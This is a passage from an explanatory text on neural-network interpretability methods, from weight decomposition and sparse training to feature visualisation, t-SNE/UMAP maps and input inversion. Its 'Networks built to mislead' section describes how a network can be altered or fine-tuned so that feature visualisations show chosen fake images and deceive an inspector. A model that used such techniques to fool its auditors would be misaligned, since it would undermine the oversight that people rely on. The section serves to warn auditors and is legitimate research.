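Switching off all the unimportant parts at once would be easier, but that test can miss parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one part raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both appear unimportant, although removing either one alone would change the output. VPD avoids this problem by trying random strengths for the parts and also using gradients to search for the most damaging strengths.

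Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which training used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 parts at each token. Many parts had a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it". Those in the attention layers often spanned several heads. The team also used the parts to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons.

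One example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for the parts of the model behind this prediction narrowed them to 150, with two main routes. One carries the information that the princess is female forward to "lost", and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing one part on the first route changed the model's top prediction to "his".

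When the researchers switched off every part they could, only six remained, nearly all from the same two routes. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, and they form a neat diagram. But when an adversary could choose the strengths of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts could produce the word, but they did not suppress the competing predictions that other parts can make.

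The decomposition leaves the model unchanged, so any loss in performance reflects inaccuracy in the explanation. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the parts marked as important, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after only 8–12% of its training. The parts marked as unimportant also mattered somewhat. An adversary given 20 steps to find damaging strengths for them had a moderate effect on the output, but one given 160 steps wrecked it. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable.

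The announcement of the method describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found otherwise when they ran VPD on single weight matrices from three models. A judge model saw four passages in which one part was active and a fifth in which a different part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

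| Source of the matrix | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues were testing VPD as a rival to their own method, and VPD was designed for whole models. Still, VPD's results on the two larger models were close to chance, and a stricter definition of when a part is active did not improve them.

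Their own method switches each part on only when a matching feature is active in the residual stream, much like a feature in a sparse autoencoder. It trains the parts to reproduce the output of their matrix, which is an easier target than the output of the whole model. It drops VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and withstand removal in any combination, so it offers less assurance that the parts are the model's own units.

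The largest model Cao and colleagues decomposed in full was GPT-2 small, whose 72 matrices they split into 442,368 parts. They looked for a circuit known from earlier research, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found parts for the main steps, including detecting that a name has occurred twice and avoiding it as the answer. Deleting one pair of parts from the weights largely removed the attention pattern used to avoid the repeated name.

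### Training with mostly zero weights

Developers can also train a model so that its weights are easier to draw. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code in the usual way, but after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept shrank during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A zero weight means no connection, so a diagram of such a model has far fewer lines.

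To measure the benefit, the researchers devised 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary, dense model with similar prediction error.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching closing mark.

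Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full sparse model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake. Correctly predicting a failure nobody had noticed is better evidence for a circuit than its small size.

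Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. For a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes the same limit.

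Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to ever match the most capable dense ones, so they tried training a sparse model alongside a dense four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on predicting colons.

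Most of the remaining weights still have no simple description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where the predictions changed. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of the text. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed reliably. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, the rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

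The small circuits may not be faithful either. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then applied the same kind of search to a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

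In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer back to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person also worked. When both people were the same sex, the full model was right about 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always failed. Those circuits used this shortcut, which the full model cannot have been relying on. Drori switched units off completely instead of holding them at their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the search method, but they don't settle whether training with sparse weights makes a model easier to understand.

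## Synthesising the input that most excites a unit

Voss and colleagues could label the two units a weight connects because they had pictures, made by feature visualisation, of what each unit responds to. Researchers usually make such pictures by *activation maximisation*, which keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image step by step to increase the unit's activation.

### Following the gradient to an image

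Let a(**x**) be the unit's activation when the network receives the image **x**. The procedure is:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient of a(**x**) with respect to every pixel.
3. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, **x** → **x** + η · ∂a/∂**x**, where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat until the activation hardly rises any more.

For the edge filter in the previous section, the gradient is the filter itself. Each step brightens the left and darkens the right, so the noise turns into the same vertical edge we see when we draw the weights. But we can also compute the gradient for units in later layers, which have no weights for individual pixels.

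The filter's activation would rise forever if the pixels could take any value. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who introduced the method, therefore rescaled the image after each step to the average size of their training examples, measured as the length of the pixel vector. Later versions often subtract a penalty instead and look for the image that maximises

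a(**x**) − λR(**x**)

R is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much this counts.

Following the gradient leads to a peak in the unit's activation, but not necessarily the highest one, so Erhan and colleagues expected different starting points to give different pictures. But in their small networks, trained on handwritten digits and patches of photographs, nine random starts mostly gave roughly the same pattern for a unit.

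Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to the output scores of an image classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which also introduced saliency maps. An image synthesised to maximise the score for a class shows what the network has learned about the class as a whole.

### Keeping out the noise

On larger networks, the procedure without a penalty produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns that still excites the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give wrong outputs. Real photographs don't contain such patterns, so training does little to stop the network from responding to them. The network's structure probably contributes too, because many layers shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions, which leaves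 a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Researchers have tried several ways to get more natural images:

- *Blurring* the image at each step removes fine detail. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels has a similar effect. Both also weaken real edges.
- *Jitter* moves the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step, often with a slight rotation and change of size. Patterns that work only in one exact position lose their advantage.
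- *Frequency-space parametrisation* describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. Rescaling the waves makes broad shapes change faster than fine detail. The best possible image stays the same, but the search tends to reach a different one.
- *Learned image priors* restrict the search to images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

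*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such restrictions to get clearer pictures. Olah and colleagues used frequency space and, over 2,560 steps, randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 5%.

Because one picture may show only part of what excites a unit, they also optimised several images at once, adding a term that rewards differences between them. One unit's single image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that excited the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The extra term can also introduce irrelevant details, because it rewards any difference between the images.

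### DeepDream and later methods

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google blog post, made the method widely known. One of its examples shows how the resulting images can reveal a fault in training. Images made to excite a network's "dumbbell" output contained dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The team suspected that none of the training images showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

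They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer detected, by increasing the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the first steps made it more birdlike, which made the bird detectors respond more strongly, and so on until a detailed bird appeared. Early layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while later ones added whole objects. The team released the code two weeks later as *DeepDream* (2015), and people used it largely to make art. The images explain a layer only loosely, because they also depend on the starting photograph.

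The 2017 method worked poorly on newer and deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that its images for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than real photographs. Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their averages over real photographs and adjusts only the phases:

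**x** = F⁻¹(**r** · e^(i**φ**))

Here **r** contains the fixed magnitudes, **φ** the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. For one network, six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 82–97% of MACO's images, compared with 20–64% of images from the 2017 method.

An image can excite the unit more while looking less realistic. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random cropping and added noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images looked less like real ones. They also point out that a picture may have to look unnatural to reveal that a network relies on something it shouldn't.

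*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in a few layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the references are the patches of photographs that excite it most. This discourages the repeated patterns common in earlier pictures, since an image filled with dog noses produces many more strong nose activations than a photograph of a dog does.

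A photograph of a bird often contains grass, which a beak detector may ignore. VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the chosen unit. Görgün and colleagues found the pictures easier to understand than those of earlier methods in tests that included a user study. But a picture built to resemble reference photographs can include their irrelevant contents if the relevance estimates are wrong.

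Other recent methods use image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, produce a picture that excites the unit. The picture is realistic, but it is again hard to separate the unit's influence on it from the generator's. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies features inside an image generator itself. It starts from a picture made by steering the generator towards the feature, then adjusts a compressed version of that picture to excite the feature at a chosen step of the generation process.

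### Prompts instead of pictures

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". One can treat the tokens' vectors as adjustable numbers and replace each finished vector with the nearest real token, but the activation often drops when this happens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore search among real tokens, using a method adapted from attacks on language models. They maximise

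activation − λ · (average surprise per token)

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, so the penalty favours fluent text. The search keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, each with a different λ. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help at each position, then makes 32 variants of every prompt, each with one token replaced. It runs all the variants through the model, because the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a token. It keeps the best prompt for each λ and repeats the process 300 times.

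One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search found that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo", the misspelling "exmaple", and, strongly, to combinations such as "ie for example", which would be almost impossible to find in ordinary text. Synthesised prompts about as fluent as normal writing reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best real passages from 500 million tokens of text.

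Synthesis did not always do better than searching real text. For random directions in the residual stream, real passages gave slightly higher values than reasonably fluent synthesised ones. The outcome also depends on the random starting prompt. Sixty searches for the "example" neuron, with different starting prompts, reached top activations from 2.4 to 10.2. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron also responded to many prompts unrelated to examples. For another neuron, the search found stronger activations than any real text produced, but Thompson and colleagues still could not say what the neuron did.

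*ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard test of how well such methods combine strong activation with fluency. *ADAPT* (2026) combines several search techniques and also tests whether people can understand the resulting prompts. Three raters, one of them an author, saw each feature's label, its top real examples and three synthesised prompts, then rated how clearly each prompt showed the same pattern. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly better than those from the alternative methods. The highest rating required a prompt to match the real examples, so a prompt that revealed something new about a feature would have scored lower.

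### When the top examples mislead

Searching a dataset for the inputs that excite a unit most is simpler than synthesis, and the automatic labels described earlier usually start from such examples. These examples can give a false impression because they come from one kind of text or image. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences that excited it most in questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

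To see how common this was, the researchers collected sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Some sets contained the sentences that most excited a neuron, and others were random. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found one in 20 of the 25 neuron sets and 4 of the 29 random sets, so the patterns weren't just imagined. But a single neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the datasets, and random directions in BERT's activations produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

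Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the problem partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. Within a region, the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be close together and therefore similar, even if the direction has no single meaning. The researchers recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets. Synthesised inputs are not limited to one dataset, but they are even more extreme, so they may be just as unrepresentative of what a unit usually does.

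### Whether the pictures help people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can use the pictures to predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw reference images that excited a unit of InceptionV1 strongly or weakly. These were either synthetic images made by the 2017 method or real photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

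| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% (±4) |
| Real photographs | 92% (±2) |
| One synthetic image, in a second experiment | 65% (±5) |
| One real photograph, in a second experiment | 73% (±4) |

People without reference images did little better than chance, so the synthetic images helped. Real photographs helped more, and participants who saw them gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people. The experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants. The task also favoured real photographs somewhat, because the new images were photographs from the same collection. But people usually want to know how a network handles real images, so the task is still a reasonable test.

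Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 people. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither larger networks nor more training images made the units easier to understand. With real photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The researchers made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to make them. For the other seven networks, synthetic images helped people less than real photographs did. This held even for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, although its synthetic images helped people more than those of the ordinary version.

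These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one new photograph excited the unit about as much as any in the collection and the other about as little. For two of the networks, the researchers also used somewhat less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. People's accuracy then fell almost to chance with synthetic references and dropped sharply with real ones. Both kinds of reference show what excites a unit most, and people seem to learn little from them about how it behaves in general.

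Fel and colleagues used a different task to test MACO on 174 people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one that would excite an output unit more. MACO's images improved their choices, but images from the 2017 method were not significantly better than no images.

### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the pictures can be entirely unrelated to what a network does with real images. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A classifier E outputs 1 for a real photograph and 0 for an image produced during feature visualisation. The new unit A then computes, in simplified form,

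A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E = 1, so the first term is zero and A responds to feathers. During visualisation, E = 0, so the second term is zero and the synthesised image shows a doughnut. The classifier's job is easy because the images start as noise and never come to look like photographs, and it was right 99.49% of the time.

The researchers could make a unit's visualisation show any picture they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. When they altered the visualisation of every output unit, the network's accuracy on real photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, they gave all 512 units of a layer nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. In this case, they added units that stay inactive on real photographs but become active at the much higher activations that synthetic images cause.

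*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) achieves a similar deception by fine-tuning the existing weights, so there are no added units for an inspector to find. The fine-tuning changes the unit's response mainly in a small region of possible inputs around the starting noise, which steers the search towards a chosen image. The attack worked better on models with more parameters.

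Few developers may have a reason to do this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared the activations caused by a synthetic image of a class, such as "cat", with those caused by real photographs of it. On their scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant no more similar than photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 over roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes the synthetic image largely differently from the photographs, even though both activate the "cat" output. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) similarly found that a simple classifier could distinguish optimised text prompts from natural ones by the model's activations.

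Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. Imagine that someone knows exactly which inputs excite a unit most and least, and that its activation ranges from 0 to 10. Always guessing 5 would never be wrong by more than 5. The theorem states that no way of using this knowledge can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. Whatever the method of prediction, there is another network with the same two extremes for which it is wrong by at least

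(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

on some input. Even the question of whether an input's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range has no guaranteed answer. Guarantees require strong extra knowledge, for example that the unit is a linear function of a single input.

This result concerns the worst case. The 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that the pictures carry information about ordinary units, at least at the extremes, but nobody can tell from a picture alone whether a particular unit is ordinary.

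### Uses that remain

Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise against relying on it to audit a model that someone else trained. The dumbbell pictures were useful for exploration because they suggested that the network had learned to expect an arm, which its developers could check with photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor. Synthesis can also find rare triggers, such as "exmaple", that a dataset search would probably miss. Researchers can test any trigger it finds by running the model on it.

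Researchers now apply this method to directions as well as single units. *SALVE* (2025) uses it to visualise sparse-autoencoder features in vision networks, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses it to inspect directions meant to represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". In the latter paper, the synthetic images agreed with the patterns in real examples.

Neuroscientists use the method to study the brain. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) builds a neural-network model of how parts of the human visual system respond to pictures, then synthesises images that should excite a chosen part. Brain scans of people looking at the images can then test the prediction.

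## Maps and inversions of learned representations

A synthesised image shows what strongly activates one unit or direction, but a layer produces a new activation vector for every input. To get an overview of a layer, researchers often collect thousands or millions of these vectors and plot each one as a dot on a two-dimensional map, with similar vectors close together. The vectors may have hundreds of dimensions, so the map loses much of the information in them.

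### Making a flat map

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each vector's positions along the first two directions become its coordinates on the map.

The first two principal components may cover very little of the variation. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into 768-dimensional vectors. The first two components accounted for only 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA map was blurry.

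*t-SNE* (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up on preserving distances in general and tries to keep each point's neighbours close to it. It dates from van der Maaten and Hinton's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008) and works like this:

1. Turn the distances from each vector **x**ᵢ to all the others into neighbour probabilities, p(j|i) = exp(−‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the other points.
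2. Choose the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, the *perplexity*.
3. Average p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divide by the number of points, which gives one value pᵢⱼ for each pair.
4. Place the points on the map at positions **y** and calculate a matching value for each pair there, qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖**y**ᵢ − **y**ⱼ‖²), divided by the sum over all pairs.
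5. Move the points, following the gradient, to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of values:

divergence = Σ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The divergence is zero if all the p and q values agree. Neighbours that end up far apart on the map have a large p and a small q, which adds a lot to the divergence. Points that were never neighbours have a p close to zero. The method pushes them apart, but their original distance hardly matters.

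*UMAP* (2018) introduced uniform manifold approximation and projection, an alternative to t-SNE that also starts from each point's nearest neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues compare both methods to a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are tighter, and the other differences seem to matter little. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, both methods produced clusters with clear topics, such as video games or mathematics. UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries.

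### What a map keeps and loses

Suppose a layer's activations for nine words form three groups of three, with equal distances inside each group, and we run t-SNE with a perplexity of 2:

| Group | Distance between members | Distance to the nearest other group | Probability a member gives each of its two companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 1 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Months | 10 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Colours | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

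The probabilities are the same in every row, so t-SNE's objective favours three equally compact clusters. The map correctly shows which words are neighbours, but it does not show that the months are ten times as spread out as the weekdays, or that the colours are ten times as far from the other two groups as those groups are from each other.

Even the gaps between clusters can be misleading. Suppose four activations form two pairs, with a squared distance of 1 within each pair and 9 between the pairs. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 109. This multiplies every term in the formula for p(j|i) by the same factor, which cancels, so t-SNE can produce exactly the same map. Yet the distance between the pairs, originally three times the distance within them, is now only 4% greater.

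In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this fact to prove that a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no clustering. They also built an "impostor" version of a real dataset on 2,638 cells, with much weaker clusters but practically the same map. t-SNE can also hide real clusters, as it did when they added a single point at the centre of a high-dimensional dataset that had two.

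Biologists use these maps to sort cells by gene activity, and some have measured the distortion. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average dissimilarity was above 0.7, where 1 means no overlap, which corresponds to sharing fewer than about 14 of the 30. The maps' rankings of which cell types were closest to each other correlated at 0.4 or less with those in the full data. Within small groups of cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew by a factor of 4 to 200. They concluded that the maps are counter-productive even for exploring data. They also built a method that forces any dataset into the shape of an elephant, and it preserved distances about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

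Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that it tested only distances. They found that a cell's neighbours on the map were of the same type as the cell over 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, and under 62% for PCA and the elephant. Every method kept less than 40% of a cell's exact nearest neighbours, so most of a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map are of its type but were not its nearest neighbours in the original data. The cell types came from clustering, which might have favoured maps that show clusters, but simulated cells with known types gave the same result.

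The two sides disagree more about whether such a map is worth drawing than about the numbers. Lause and colleagues accept that the map distorts distances and that any idea drawn from it needs testing in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues, whose review Kobak also co-wrote, add that distances between clusters on a t-SNE or UMAP map should not be interpreted at all.

### Atlases and feature maps

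In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped activations with pictures instead of dots, because a dot doesn't show what an activation represents. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, took the activation vector at one random position in each, and arranged the vectors on a map with UMAP. Then they laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell, and used feature visualisation to synthesise an image for each average. They also labelled each cell with the class it most supports, which they estimated by multiplying the activations by the gradient of the class score.

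In a middle layer, one side of the atlas runs from animal heads through fur and legs to the ground under the animals' feet, then to beaches and open water. Other regions contain text, people and fruit. When filtered to the activations that support "fireboat", the atlas shows windows, cranes and water, which later layers presumably combine.

An atlas can show only what the sampled photographs contain, and a badly chosen grid size can hide a feature by averaging. The path from water to cliffs is smooth on the flat map, but Carter and colleagues do not know whether it is also smooth in the original space. UMAP arranges each layer separately, so similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers or models, which makes the atlases hard to compare.

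For language models, researchers now mostly map the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so each dot stands for a feature. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a map for a whole model. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* let users browse one to find features for steering, but the company has since retired the demo and the API. These maps have the same distortions as any other. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) warns that UMAP's distorted distances and overlapping dots can hide real structure, and focuses on features related to a few chosen concepts. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) instead arrange the features at several levels of detail, so users can start with broad themes and zoom in.

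### Recovering the input

*Inversion* means searching for an input that would produce a given activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this for image networks in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015). If **h** is the activation that a photograph produced and h(**x**) is the activation for a candidate image **x**, the search minimises

‖h(**x**) − **h**‖² + λR(**x**)

where R again penalises images that look unnatural. The search resembles feature visualisation, except that it aims for one particular activation instead of the highest possible one.

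If an inversion cannot recover some information, the layer has discarded it. In the imaginary credit model, applicant B's activations are 0.6 and 0.3. From these we can work out that B's debt is 0.8 and that income and savings add up to 0.4, but not how the 0.4 divides between them. Applicant A's activations show only that income and savings add up to at least 1. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers of an image network still held enough information to reconstruct a close copy of the photograph, though details such as position and colour could differ to varying degrees.

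*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost always produce different vectors at the last token of a transformer language model, so these models almost never lose part of their input. Many people had assumed otherwise, because transformers contain steps that can merge different values.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's parameters. The functions in a standard transformer are so smooth that this distance is either zero for every setting of the parameters or zero only on a set without volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a setting that gives the prompts different vectors. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the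 same vector, and ordinary training doesn't change this. The credit model is different because ReLU has a sharp corner and income can take any value, whereas there are only finitely many prompts of a given length.

The researchers also looked for pairs of prompts with identical vectors. They compared about 5 billion pairs in each search and found no matches. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a match.

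Their method, SipIt, recovers the input tokens from left to right. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so once SipIt has recovered the earlier tokens, it can try candidates for the next one until the model produces the observed vector. It uses the gradient to order the candidates.

| Model | Test | Tokens recovered | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
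| GPT-2 Small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, low-precision weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low-precision weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 549 seconds |

Trying candidates in random order also recovered the GPT-2 prompts but took over an hour per prompt. SipIt needs the vectors at every position. The theorem implies that the vector at the last position is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for using it alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies gradient-based recovery from the last layer, also describes the difficulty as computational, since a single correct answer must exist. Because text can be recovered from activations, a company that stores a model's activations is in effect storing its users' text.

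### Information that the model does not use

An inversion can show that activations contain some information without showing that the model uses it. Nikolaou and colleagues consider their theorem a sound basis for studying what activations contain, but it holds equally for a network with random weights, which has not learned to use its input for anything. If the credit model had a third activation that copied the applicant's postcode but had zero weight in the score, an inversion would recover the postcode perfectly, although changing the postcode could never alter a decision. Successful reconstruction from a text description has the same limitation. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

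Carter and colleagues tested an idea from their atlas. One of the images that supported "great white shark" resembled a baseball. They suspected that a single detector responded to both the ball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark".

For each of several pairs of classes, Carter and colleagues then tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class about 40% of the time, and about half the time with the best corner and size. The researchers also tested patches of random noise, to check whether the original patches worked merely by covering up evidence for the original class. They tested only one network, and not every image in the atlas led to a working patch.

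### How a model counts characters

The most detailed case concerns text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code. To predict where a line will break, a language model has to track how many characters the line already contains, but its input is only a number for each token, which doesn't give the token's length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

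In the main example, the last line is 42 characters long, the limit is about 50, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, so the model should start a new line.

The character count increases along a curve through the activation space rather than a straight line, even though a *probe*, a simple predictor trained on activations, predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the second-layer activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. This is a much safer use of PCA than the Wikipedia map, where two dimensions captured 6.6%.

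The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in only a few dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would either lie too close together to distinguish or need enormously long vectors, while a separate direction for each count would take 150 dimensions. The curve also lets the model compare counts by rotating them.

The model keeps a similar curve for the width of the previous line. One attention head rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so it attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. This head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes counts across the whole range. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary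 can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary would rank a place that needed a line break above one that didn't about 91% of the time.

To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its main dimensions from one early layer. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. They also replaced the count in the aluminum example:

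**h** → **h** − **μ**₄₂ + **μ**_c

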